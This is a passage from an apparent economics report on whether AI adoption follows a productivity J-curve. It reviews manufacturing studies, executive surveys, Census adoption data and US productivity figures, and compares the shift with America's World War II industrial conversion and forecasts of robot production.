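McElheran and colleagues, who found that factories with good digital systems were more likely to use AI, also studied what happened to productivity. They used the same 2021 Census Bureau survey of plants and a second dataset that follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, and the surviving firms to 2021.

In the 2021 survey, plant managers reported whether they relied on AI in six activities, such as quality control and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision. McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index. They report the effect of using one *standard deviation* more AI, a measure of how much plants typically differ from the average.

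Plants that used more AI produced more, but they were also larger and had more equipment. Among plants with similar size, industry, management, staff education and equipment, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity. AI's actual effect may be worse than this estimate, because well-run plants may adopt it first for reasons the survey does not capture.

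To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used managers' answers about obstacles to AI as an *instrumental variable*, which should make a plant more likely to use AI without affecting its productivity in any other way. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the index and produced about 6 percent less per worker. If AI caused that whole difference, an increase of one standard deviation in the index, about 12 times as large, would cut output per worker by more than half and TFP by about 44 percent. Profits would fall by about 11 million dollars, roughly the average plant's entire profit.

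The 44 percent applies only to marginal adopters, plants that used AI because they happened to have the expertise and would otherwise have gone without. They made up about 3 percent of the sample. Plants that would have used AI anyway do not affect the estimate. Compared with the average plant, marginal adopters more often belonged to a company with several plants, but they were much less likely to have highly digitized operations or to share a site with headquarters. They probably had good reason to try AI but too little data to train it well. There was no measurable loss when the calculation was repeated using managers' statements that AI was in wide use at their plant.

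The estimate is also fragile because the method multiplies the gap between the two groups of plants by 12, including any part of the gap that has nothing to do with AI. Perhaps the few managers who named a lack of expertise had looked into AI seriously and ran better plants to begin with. McElheran and colleagues have good evidence against this. In workshops that make small custom orders, and in companies with a single plant, the answers about expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity. If managers who named the problem simply ran better plants, a productivity gap should have appeared there too. A loss is therefore believable, but its size is very uncertain.

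Comparing each firm with its own past gives a much smaller productivity loss. Assuming almost no manufacturer used AI in 2012, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use by 2017 was associated with a fall of about 2 percent in total factor productivity.

At least part of the loss was a real delay. Plants that used AI accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, which suggests that they were rebuilding their production and that customers had to wait for some of the missing output. A failure by statisticians to count the plants' investment in new methods would not by itself explain why half-finished goods piled up.

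### Why older factories did worse

The losses estimated with instrumental variables came almost entirely from older plants. At plants more than 25 years old, the estimated loss in TFP was 68 percent, while younger plants showed no clear effect. Older plants that used AI also gave up some of their management practices. Employees below management reviewed performance figures less often, and fewer of them knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to this change in the December 2025 version of their study, up from about one-third in the April 2025 version.

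Such practices are organization capital, and they work because production-line workers supply much of the information. A plant that has refined them for decades has more to lose when it replaces them with a system that predicts problems from data. This loss is easy to overlook beforehand because nobody has listed the practices as an asset.

The age of the firm mattered too. The estimates for the 55,000 firms imply the following effects of one standard deviation more AI use:

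| Age of firm | Effect on TFP, 2012–2017 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | 0.0% |

Firms younger than about 13 years gained from the start. 50-year-old firms lost the most and had recovered none of that loss by 2021. Firms that strongly emphasized new products and new markets lost less than half as much as the average firm, perhaps because they could spread the cost of AI over growing sales.

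Among firms of all ages taken together, those that used more AI in 2017 later grew faster. Over four years, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 percent more growth in employment, 0.5 percent in sales and 0.3 percent in sales per worker, while total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5 percent. The J-curve predicts this upturn, but it is small. A firm that had lost about 2 percent of its productivity by 2017 had regained only a fraction of it by 2021. The loss and the later gain are based on different measures of productivity, and the year each firm adopted AI is unknown, so the data don't show when the average firm breaks even. The data on later growth also leave out firms that closed, which may include the ones whose AI projects went worst.

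Companies with several plants may have done better than these figures suggest. Plants that did not use AI had about 40 percent higher output per worker if they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere. This estimate relies on the same kind of instrumental variable as the 44 percent loss and deserves the same caution.

These results predate generative AI. A chatbot that helps an office worker draft letters requires a firm to change far less than a factory system does, so any dip in productivity should be shallower. But an agent that takes over a whole process might disrupt a firm as much as the factory systems did. The study therefore shows that AI can produce a J-curve, mainly in older firms, but it is weak evidence of how deep or long the dip will be with current AI.

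### Firms in the generative AI period

In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) measured a firm's investment in AI by how many of its employees had AI skills, from older machine learning to AI agents. They found that firms investing more in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years but not in the decade before.

Between 2018 and 2024, firms whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average increased their TFP by 7.5 percentage points more, or roughly one point a year, according to Long's (2026) *Fact of the Week* summary for the think tank ITIF. Their sales per worker grew by 6.2 points more. The result held when the researchers controlled for earlier productivity trends, acquisitions, offshoring and the pandemic.

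Babina and colleagues also used job descriptions to identify jobs that build organization capital. About 58 percent of AI jobs did, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. The productivity gains came from the AI jobs that build organization capital, whose share of all AI jobs rose from about half in 2010 to nearly two-thirds in 2024.

This is what the J-curve would predict. The timing is weaker evidence. A decade without gains followed by several good years could mean that firms were slow to reorganize, but AI was also far more capable in 2024 than in 2014, and better AI would produce the same pattern even if reorganization took no time. Only the last two of the six years came after ChatGPT's release, so much of the gain may come from older kinds of AI.

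The measure also records no AI investment by firms that buy AI without hiring specialists, such as an accounting office that gives everyone a chatbot subscription. If these firms gain less than those that build their own systems, the results overstate what a typical firm can expect.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) covers more ordinary users of AI. Its survey asked nearly 750 American executives, most of them chief financial officers, what AI had done for their firms. Most replied in November and December 2025. More than half of the firms had invested in AI.

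The survey measured productivity in two ways. Respondents estimated directly how much AI had raised output per worker, and their answers averaged 1.8 percent for 2025, with 3.0 percent expected for 2026. They also reported how AI had changed revenue and employment, from which the researchers calculated the gain. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.5 percent and reduced its staff by 0.1 percent, for example, revenue per employee would be about 0.6 percent higher. The gain calculated this way for 2025 was only about 0.8 percent in finance and other highly skilled services, and about 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and less skilled services.

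Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because revenue follows later. An insurer that answers customers faster might earn more only when those customers renew their policies. Better quality may also take time to show in sales. But the executives could instead be too optimistic. They may notice that a report took an hour instead of a day, but overlook that the time saved went into meetings. Repeating the survey could help decide between these explanations, because delayed revenue should eventually arrive. The executives expected the calculated gains to roughly double in 2026, and to exceed 2 percent in finance and other highly skilled services.

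Their firms were still spending little. The median planned AI budget for 2026 was 35,000 dollars and the median firm had 118 employees, so a typical budget was around 300 dollars per employee. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), by the same researchers, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". As reasons for not investing at all, 42 percent of executives said that AI was too immature and 36 percent said that their staff lacked training. Some of those who called AI too immature may have been waiting for it to improve.

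The respondents came from a regular survey panel, professional bodies and the alumni of one university, so they may be better informed than executives in general. Few work at very small businesses. To produce estimates for the whole economy, the researchers weighted the answers to match its mix of firm sizes and industries, but this cannot correct for any difference in how well informed the respondents are. Finance chiefs may also know little about how employees use AI day to day.

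*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold among customers that had joined by June 2025, so about half of the total increase came from existing customers. Some of the growth may reflect longer answers rather than more work, since the study measures the amount of text produced.

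The researchers also looked at 1,764 organizations six months after they subscribed, and at more than 17 million messages. Employees used ChatGPT for many kinds of work, most often to write, communicate and pull information together. People early in their careers sent many more messages than senior staff. Listed American companies that subscribed were larger and more valuable than those that didn't, and they spent more, relative to their size, on research and on sales and administration. The researchers take this spending as a sign that subscribers had already built more intangible capital.

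Growing use inside the same firms fits the idea that they need time to learn what AI is good for. But the study does not estimate whether AI made the firms more productive. It also excludes personal accounts, smaller subscriptions, products from other AI companies, and software that calls OpenAI's models directly, such as a system that processes claims without anyone typing into a chat window. The data are therefore better at showing how people work with AI than how far firms have automated tasks. All the researchers worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

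### How many businesses use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. The Bureau widened it that month to any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent, mostly because of the new wording.

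Figures since then are comparable with one another. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3 percent of businesses used AI in the first half of November 2025 and 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026. Canada's survey question has stayed consistent for longer. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (Agyekum, 2026) cites official figures showing that the share of Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 6.1 to 19.2 percent in two years.

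Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to be using AI within six months, and the actual share at the end of June was in line with this, according to an April note from the Federal Reserve (2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20 to 23 percent expected to use AI within six months. By early October, the share using AI was slightly above that range.

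Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the October data that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.8 percent of firms with 20 to 49. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32 percent of employees.

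Other sources give much higher figures. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of the business customers of Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares this figure with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than a third of respondents worked for organizations with over a billion dollars in revenue. Workers may also use AI before their employers do, as in a survey that Allen (2026) summarizes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

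| Who was asked or observed | Period | Share using or paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses, Census Bureau | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| American businesses with at least 250 employees, Census Bureau | Average of surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Ramp's business customers | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% |
| American individuals using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |

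The Census figure is the best guide to how many American businesses use AI, because it comes from a nationally representative survey. But none of these figures measures how much work AI does. A bakery that used a chatbot to write one advertisement counts as much in the Census total as an insurer whose AI agents process hundreds of claims a day.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Census answers about jobs are similar. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7 percent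 of businesses said AI had not changed their headcount in the past six months, and the rest were about evenly divided between increases and cuts.

### Whether the payoff began in 2025

American productivity growth picked up as AI was spreading, and economists disagree about whether AI was the cause. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who had helped develop the theory of the J-curve, argued that the country was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) describes his reasoning. The government had cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy had kept growing at a healthy pace, so fewer workers than first estimated had produced the same output. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the previous decade's average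 of 1.4 percent, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

The official figures for 2025 were lower. In early March the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or BLS (2026), reported average growth of 2.2 percent for the year. Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8 percent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, so Brynjolfsson may have used a measure closer to this one. Later in March the BLS lowered the two figures to 2.1 and 2.5 percent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

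BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on November 5, incorporates a wider revision of the national accounts and puts productivity growth at 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent from the previous quarter, but one quarter is weak evidence of the trend, and the Bureau plans to revise the figure on December 8.

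The timing of recent productivity growth does not fit a payoff from AI very well. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, though only about 5 percent of businesses were using AI at the beginning of that year. In 2025 about twice as many used it, but productivity growth slowed. Growth since the end of 2019 has averaged 2.2 percent a year, above the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.

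In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) similarly find that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the pickup in productivity mostly reflects causes from before generative AI spread. They note that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all, but think it likely that its effects on productivity will eventually be large and lasting.

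TFP gives even less support for the claim that the country had already reached the part of the J-curve where measured productivity takes off. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that TFP rose by only 0.8 percent in 2025 and that its growth had slowed two years in a row. Unlike output per hour, TFP does not rise merely because companies invest heavily in equipment such as data centers. The weak figure counts against the claim of a takeoff, but it does not rule out a J-curve, because uncounted intangible investment may be holding TFP down.

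The figure for hours worked may also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* notes that the job records used to correct the official data leave out unauthorized immigrants who are still working. If the count misses more of these workers than it used to, hours worked will look too low and productivity growth too high. The job revision that led Brynjolfsson to see a surge could then be partly a counting error.

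AI may still have contributed to productivity growth. Imas, who had earlier seen no effect of AI in the national figures, took the revised data in March 2026 as a first sign of one. If the whole economy had gained the 0.4 to 0.8 percent that the finance executives' answers implied, AI would account for between a sixth and a third of productivity growth in 2025. But a contribution of that size is hard to reconcile with the nine in ten executives who saw no effect, and it could not explain the faster growth of 2024. The Federal Reserve staff's account is more convincing on present evidence.

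In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a note on how to tell whether AI's effects were spreading. The note distinguishes between growth from building data centers and growth from using AI, and recommends watching the job market and national productivity for signs of growth from use. At the time, these showed only limited signs of a broad change, although investors had already reacted strongly to news about AI.

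### Little use, small gains or a J-curve

Small effects in national statistics could mean that AI does too little work to matter yet, that it does a lot of work but adds little, or that firms are still building what they need to benefit from it. Much of the evidence fits more than one of these explanations.

Low use alone could account for most of what executives report. Suppose workers use AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week and get 15 percent more done in that time, like the customer support workers in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. Their total output would rise by less than 0.6 percent. If this happened only in firms that employ 32 percent of the workforce, national output would rise by about 0.2 percent. That increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the economy, and few executives would notice the gain in their own firms.

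But low use does not explain why factories that adopted AI became less productive, or why older ones lost the most, since a technology that a firm barely uses should have little effect on it. The losses at American manufacturers, followed by faster growth among survivors, are the clearest sign of a J-curve in any of these data. The evidence of recovery is weaker. By 2021, 50-year-old firms had regained none of their lost productivity, which is also what one would expect if the AI of that period was of little use to them.

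Babina and colleagues found a 7.5-point difference in TFP growth, which counts against the view that AI's gains are always small. They also found that the gains came from jobs that build organization capital, which suggests that the gains depend on reorganization. However, successful firms may hire more people for such jobs, and the researchers' checks can make this explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

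The gap between the productivity gains finance executives perceive and those their revenue implies is weak evidence of a J-curve, because delayed gains and wishful thinking would both produce it. Their budgets, at around 300 dollars per employee, are more informative. They are too small for most firms to have begun a costly reorganization, unless the firms are relying mainly on staff time that the budgets leave out. If most firms have not begun, today's modest productivity gains are not the bottom of a J-curve for them, and any dip from reorganizing is still to come.

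No study has yet followed firms using generative AI through an initial fall in productivity and a later rise. Agyekum has designed a way to look for this pattern. The method is to rank firms by how much of their payroll, before ChatGPT, went to occupations whose tasks language models can do, and compare their later productivity growth. The difference in productivity growth is then divided by the difference in AI use. For example, if productivity rose by 1 percent more in the highly exposed firms and 20 percentage points more of them used AI, the estimated gain would be about 5 percent for each additional adopter.

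Large gains among a few adopters would suggest that AI is mainly underused, while tiny gains among many adopters would suggest that it adds little. To look for a J-curve, Agyekum also plans to track firms by years since they adopted AI and see whether an early dip in productivity gives way to a gain. So far the method has worked on simulated data for 20,000 firms, and the next step is to apply it to real Canadian firms' records.

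## How fast American industry converted in World War II

Unlike the firms in these data, which could mostly adopt AI at their own pace, American industry had to convert on the government's schedule in the Second World War. The government ended car production early in 1942, and by that summer nearly the whole car industry was working on military goods. The conversion still took years rather than months, and it depended on conditions that few firms adopting AI can expect, though some people who expect rapid change from AI and robots cite it as a precedent.

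### From cars to bombers

In May 1940, as France was falling to Germany, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) recounts that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought the country lacked the capacity to build them. American factories produced about 6,000 aircraft of all kinds in 1939, 13,000 in 1940, 26,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944.

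Roosevelt's government counted on the carmakers, which knew more about mass production than anyone else. They were slow to help at first. According to *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a history for a defense research institute, none of them had made military equipment before 1939, and only 8 percent of their workforce had moved to defense production in 1940. Car sales were finally recovering from the Depression, and the tools and factories needed for weapons would be of little use in peacetime.

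In April 1941 William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors who now ran production for the government, proposed that carmakers build 20 percent fewer cars from August. Most agreed, partly because the cut was temporary and started from record output. A rival agency then announced a cut of 50 percent without consulting Knudsen's staff. After a long argument, Knudsen ordered a cut of 43 percent.

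The attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 ended the bargaining. At its first meeting, in January 1942, the new War Production Board told carmakers to stop making passenger cars once they had filled that month's quotas. By July, an estimated 95 percent of the industry was on defense work.

Those six months show how quickly a government can stop civilian production, but war production took longer to build up. According to Wanek, it grew modestly in the first half of 1942 and rapidly only toward the end of the year. By then, many companies had already been preparing for a year or two.

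Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, shows how long a single large project could take. Ford broke ground in April 1941. By the end of 1942 the plant had completed only a few dozen B-24 bombers, because Ford struggled to find and house workers and the Army kept changing the design. In 1944, about three years after construction began, it was producing roughly one bomber an hour.

Industries that started from almost nothing took even longer. The United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry, even with massive government funding (Denain and Rivière, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, 2026).

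### How the government sped it up

The government took over most of the risk of converting. Under the usual aircraft contract, it repaid a manufacturer's audited costs and added a fixed payment for each plane delivered. A company therefore lost nothing if its first planes took far more work than expected, and it had little reason to wait for a better design before starting. A firm that reorganizes around AI, by contrast, has to cover the cost of its mistakes itself.

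The federal government also financed more than 65 percent of the wartime expansion of factories and other facilities, which cost about 26 billion dollars, according to Jaworski and Yang's *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?* (2025). Most of the rest qualified for tax breaks. Construction still took time. In the data behind the published version of Ilzetzki's study (2024), plants that spent more on buildings had no more floor space in the same month, but they did have more nine months later.

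Raw materials ran short as well. By the end of 1942 the government had issued about 60 orders restricting nearly 1,000 consumer products, which left more metal and factory space for weapons. Its first wartime system for allocating materials required each manufacturer to apply to the War Production Board every quarter. This was too cumbersome, so in 1943 the Board began to allot fixed amounts to the Army and Navy, which passed them on to their suppliers.

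Before the war, most aircraft companies built planes to order and nearly by hand. To make mass production possible, the government agreed to buy standard models and had separate centers modify them afterward. Plants could then set up production lines with interchangeable parts. Production lines also shortened training, since a new worker could learn one operation instead of a whole trade.

Some preparation began before the war. From 1938 the armed forces gave companies small "educational orders", which paid them to study a weapon's design, suggest changes that would make it easier to mass-produce, and test their methods. Winchester estimated that such an order let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year earlier.

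### Whether pressure made factories more productive

Aircraft plants became much more productive during the war, but this does not prove that large orders were the cause. The government gave contracts to the plants it expected to deliver fastest. A plant that was already improving would therefore have received more orders, and its gains would have looked like a result of those orders.

Ilzetzki gets around this problem with monthly reports that manufacturers had to send to the Army Air Forces. The reports cover 61 plants and 83 aircraft models and record the hours of work that went into the last plane each plant delivered that month. Ilzetzki uses changes in military strategy to isolate the effect of demand. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, orders rose at bomber plants regardless of how efficient each plant was. Ilzetzki therefore predicts demand for each production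 line from the output of all other plants that made the same broad type of aircraft.

This would be misleading if commanders had asked for more bombers because bombers had become easier to build, but Ilzetzki argues from the historical record that the commanders were responding to the fighting.

The January 2023 version of the study estimates that a 10 percent rise in demand for a plant's aircraft raised its total factor productivity by about 3 percent. It measures output in planes rather than dollars and accounts for extra shifts, so higher prices or longer running hours do not explain the gain. Ilzetzki's published 2024 version also finds that demand raised productivity, mainly in plants that were short of capacity.

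In the 2023 version, plants that were already using their buildings and machines heavily when the war began improved 60 to 100 percent more than other plants in the year after demand rose. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant that runs one shift can meet a larger order by adding a second, but one that already runs day and night has to find a better way to build planes, so it has more to gain from the trouble and expense of changing its methods.

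The busiest plants changed more. They were more likely to adopt mass-production methods when demand rose, and they moved about 10 percent of their production hours to smaller feeder plants within six months. Their managers also worked harder to keep workers from quitting or missing work. Plants with slack capacity did not send out more work when their orders grew.

The comparison between busy and slack plants is less certain than the average effect. When Ilzetzki controls for plant age, the shifts in strategy predict demand too weakly to give a reliable estimate. Still, the idea is also plausible outside aircraft factories. Allianz, for instance, gave its AI agents the small claims that piled up when storms overloaded its staff.

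Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cover far more products. They collected monthly figures on labor productivity for 152 ships, aircraft and vehicles, changes in unit cost for more than 500 military products, and price indices for ten categories of contract. They wanted to know whether costs fell because manufacturers gained experience or because technology improved everywhere over time.

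In peacetime these explanations are hard to separate, because total past output and elapsed time usually increase together. During the war, production rose sharply and then fell. Ford began making one armored car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The hours needed per car kept falling even after the cut, which suggests that they depended on accumulated experience rather than the current rate of output.

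Across all the products, Lafond and colleagues attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a general trend over time. Larger orders would therefore have sped up only about half of the improvement. The split varied widely between products. The estimated share due to experience may be too high if the companies that cut costs fastest also won the most orders, which is the problem Ilzetzki tried to solve. Lafond and colleagues accept that costs may have had some influence on which equipment the military bought, but argue that the fighting determined the overall volume.

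Measured "experience" can also reflect other things that grew along with output. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers. It found that earlier researchers had greatly overstated the effect of learning, because the yards had also been adding equipment.

### What conversion cost

The economist Alexander Field finds that total factor productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell during the war, because companies had to give up products they had mastered and make unfamiliar ones while materials were short.

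This is compatible with rapid improvement in aircraft plants. Suppose a factory makes cars worth 100 a year. After it converts, the same people and machines make bombers worth 60 in the first year and 90 in the third. A study of bomber production alone would find that productivity had risen by half, but the factory would still be 10 percent less productive than when it made cars.

American industry's wartime conversion resembles a productivity J-curve cut short by the end of the war. Carmakers went back to making cars, and much of what they had learned about building bombers lost its value. A firm that reorganizes around AI can expect to keep using what it has learned, unless better AI makes that knowledge obsolete.

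Much of the new plant lost its value as well. Jaworski and Yang cite estimates that peacetime industry could use anywhere from 15 to 75 percent of it, with one historian favoring a quarter to a third. They estimate that, in the long run, having a war plant raised a county's productivity by about 10 percent, but that the plants made Americans as a whole only about 0.6 percent better off.

The model does not include postwar investment in physical capital or the invention of new technology, so it could omit some benefits that spread beyond the counties with plants. The government wanted weapons quickly and was willing to waste a good deal to get them, so a small lasting benefit does not mean that conversion was slow or that it failed.

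### When the clock starts

Germany's arms production also seemed to surge, with the official index more than tripling between early 1942 and July 1944. Many historians have credited Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942. His supposed reforms included fewer types of weapon, fewer design changes and fixed prices that let companies keep part of any savings.

Scherner and Streb, in *Was armament minister Albert Speer really responsible for the German “armament miracle”?*, checked this story against the yearly audits of six aircraft companies and found steady growth instead of a sudden jump. The German government had introduced fixed prices for aircraft in 1937 and decided in 1938 to concentrate on a few types. Most of the six companies had also been adding workers and equipment for years, and they became more productive as they gained experience.

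Speer's index made the growth look more sudden than it was. His staff used two months of unusually low production as its baseline and left out the growth between 1938 and 1940. The index probably also counted repaired planes and goods made in occupied countries. Some of the growth in the workforce came from forced labor. By March 1944, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 percent of the manual workers at one company, Heinkel in Oranienburg. Scherner and Streb caution that other arms industries may have developed differently.

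The speed of the American conversion also depends on when one starts counting.

| What changed | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers leave civilian production | January 1942, order to stop making cars | July 1942, 95% of the industry on defense work | 6 months |
| Willow Run | April 1941, Ford breaks ground | 1944, about one bomber an hour | About 3 years |
| Aircraft industry | May 1940, Roosevelt's goal | 1944, highest yearly output | About 4 years |
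| Synthetic rubber | Almost no production | Established industry | 4 years |

Two to three years is a fair estimate of how long American industry took to go from serious investment to high output. Aircraft production more than tripled between 1941 and 1943, and Willow Run took about three years to reach high output. The six-month figure is the least useful of these because it leaves out the preparation beforehand and the slow start afterward.

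Little of that time was spent waiting for technology to improve, since carmakers had used production lines for decades and the B-24 had already flown. The figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how long reorganization itself takes, at least in factories. In peacetime, American manufacturers took about 12 years to rebuild around cheap electricity. The wartime conversion was perhaps four times as fast. Under the square-root rule, that would require a payoff 16 times as large if the two changes were equally hard and expensive. But the government paid most of the bill for the wartime conversion, so the payoff need not have been that large.

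### Robots

Writers who cite the wartime conversion as a precedent for AI are mostly thinking of robots. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd notes that car companies switched to planes and tanks within years and suggests that car factories could likewise switch to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of about 135 billion kilograms, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If factories converted half of their capacity by weight, they could be making nearly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. Todd expects growth to take much longer without the car factories, because going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

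Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch AI, compare growth rates before and during the war. American production of fighter planes grew by about 25 percent a year before the war and nearly tripled each year during it. Tank production grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year before the war and about 4.5 during it. In the cases they consider most comparable, including drones for the war in Ukraine, a sudden rise in demand made the factor by which production grew each year 1.4 to 2.2 times as large.

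Denain and Rivière also examine a robot's parts, and there they are far less optimistic than Todd. Each humanoid needs precise gearboxes at its joints. If every suitable gearbox now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. If robots become useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Todd's figure is at least 100 times as large, though it allows up to two more years.

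The war supports the more cautious estimate. According to Wanek, companies made trucks and jeeps mostly in converted factories, but aircraft and tanks also required new plants that the government paid for. How much of a car factory is useful therefore depends on how closely the new product resembles a car, and weight is a poor measure of that. Todd also suggests that a particular part could hold up production, and asks readers who know manufacturing how feasible the conversion would be.

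Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) relies on a similar conversion, though it does not draw on the war. It expects companies to switch existing factories and machines to making robots, which would speed up growth before they had to build new plants. Once robots can do all the physical work, it tentatively expects their number to double in a few years at first, and faster as the technology improves.

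These forecasts depend on companies redirecting their factories. Denain and Rivière note that wartime governments could order whole industries to convert. Enormous profits might persuade companies to convert too, but in 1941 American carmakers preferred to keep the profits they were already making.

### Offices

Unlike a wartime factory, an office that reorganizes around AI does not have to wait nine months for floor space, order machine tools or compete for steel. If these were the only obstacles, an insurer could convert much faster than Ford did.

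But the carmakers knew what they had to produce. The Army supplied the design, ordered the planes in large numbers and could test whether a finished bomber flew. An insurer has to find out which claims AI can handle, which checks still need a person and what to do when two departments disagree about the rules. A government could forbid insurers to process claims by hand, much as the US government stopped carmakers from making cars, but insurers would still have to work these things out.

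Waste would also be harder to tolerate in a reorganization around AI. The Army could pay for a bomber that took far too many hours to build and still send it to the front. If an insurer rushed a new process and wrongly refused thousands of claims, its customers would bear much of the harm, and regulators might stop the project.

Frequent design changes were among the worst problems in wartime production. For aircraft, the government reduced the disruption by settling on a standard model and making changes after each plane left the line. An insurer reorganizing around AI can standardize its design only after it has found one that works. With more money it can try several designs at once, but it must still wait to see how each one handles real claims.

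## How AI could shorten or avoid reorganization

An insurer that has to test new ways of organizing its work on real claims will be slow to get the full benefit of AI. But if AI could take over each claims handler's job as it stands, the insurer might not need to reorganize. If it did need to, AI might do much of the redesign. New insurers built around AI could also take customers from existing ones. AI companies could automate their own research first, which would bring better AI to everyone else sooner.

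### AI that takes over a whole job

Suppose an insurer takes on an AI claims handler much as it would a new employee. It gives the AI an account on the claims system, an email address and a supervisor, then sends it ordinary claim files. The AI works through each file from start to finish and asks a colleague when something is unclear. The insurer doesn't have to divide the job into steps for AI and steps for people, and making that division creates much of the work of reorganizing.

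In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson argues that a fast capabilities takeoff would leave firms no time to divide jobs in this way. Automation might then arrive late and all at once.

For example, suppose AI can do half of a claims handler's tasks today and will be able to do the whole job in two years. Suppose also that the insurer needs three years to divide the job between people and AI, but only six months to hand the whole job to AI. The insurer would finish sooner by waiting until AI can do everything, because the wait and the handover together take two and a half years. An outsider would see no automation for two years, and then see the whole job automated within six months.

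If AI took ten years to master the whole job, dividing it would be worthwhile, because the insurer would benefit from the new arrangement for seven and a half years. The argument therefore depends on how soon AI that can do part of a job can do all of it.

Davidson also gives a reason to expect a long gap between AI automating some tasks and automating the rest. AI has big advantages over people at some tasks, such as those that require memorizing a lot of information, and may have none at others. In 1700, most people worked in agriculture. More than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks they did may already have been automated, with methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. If AI automates a fifth of today's tasks in a similar way, firms could have decades to reorganize around it.

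Giving AI a job unchanged may also bring a smaller gain than redesigning the job, just as factories that kept their old layouts missed the largest gains from electricity. But those factories saved mainly on fuel, a small part of their costs, while wages are a large part of the cost of running a claims office. Replacing claims handlers with AI one for one could therefore be quite profitable even if nothing else in the office changed.

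AI that matches a typical employee may still not match a team. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI agents form firms. In its main example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A weak skill holds back a strong one, so each worker's overall competence is only 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5.

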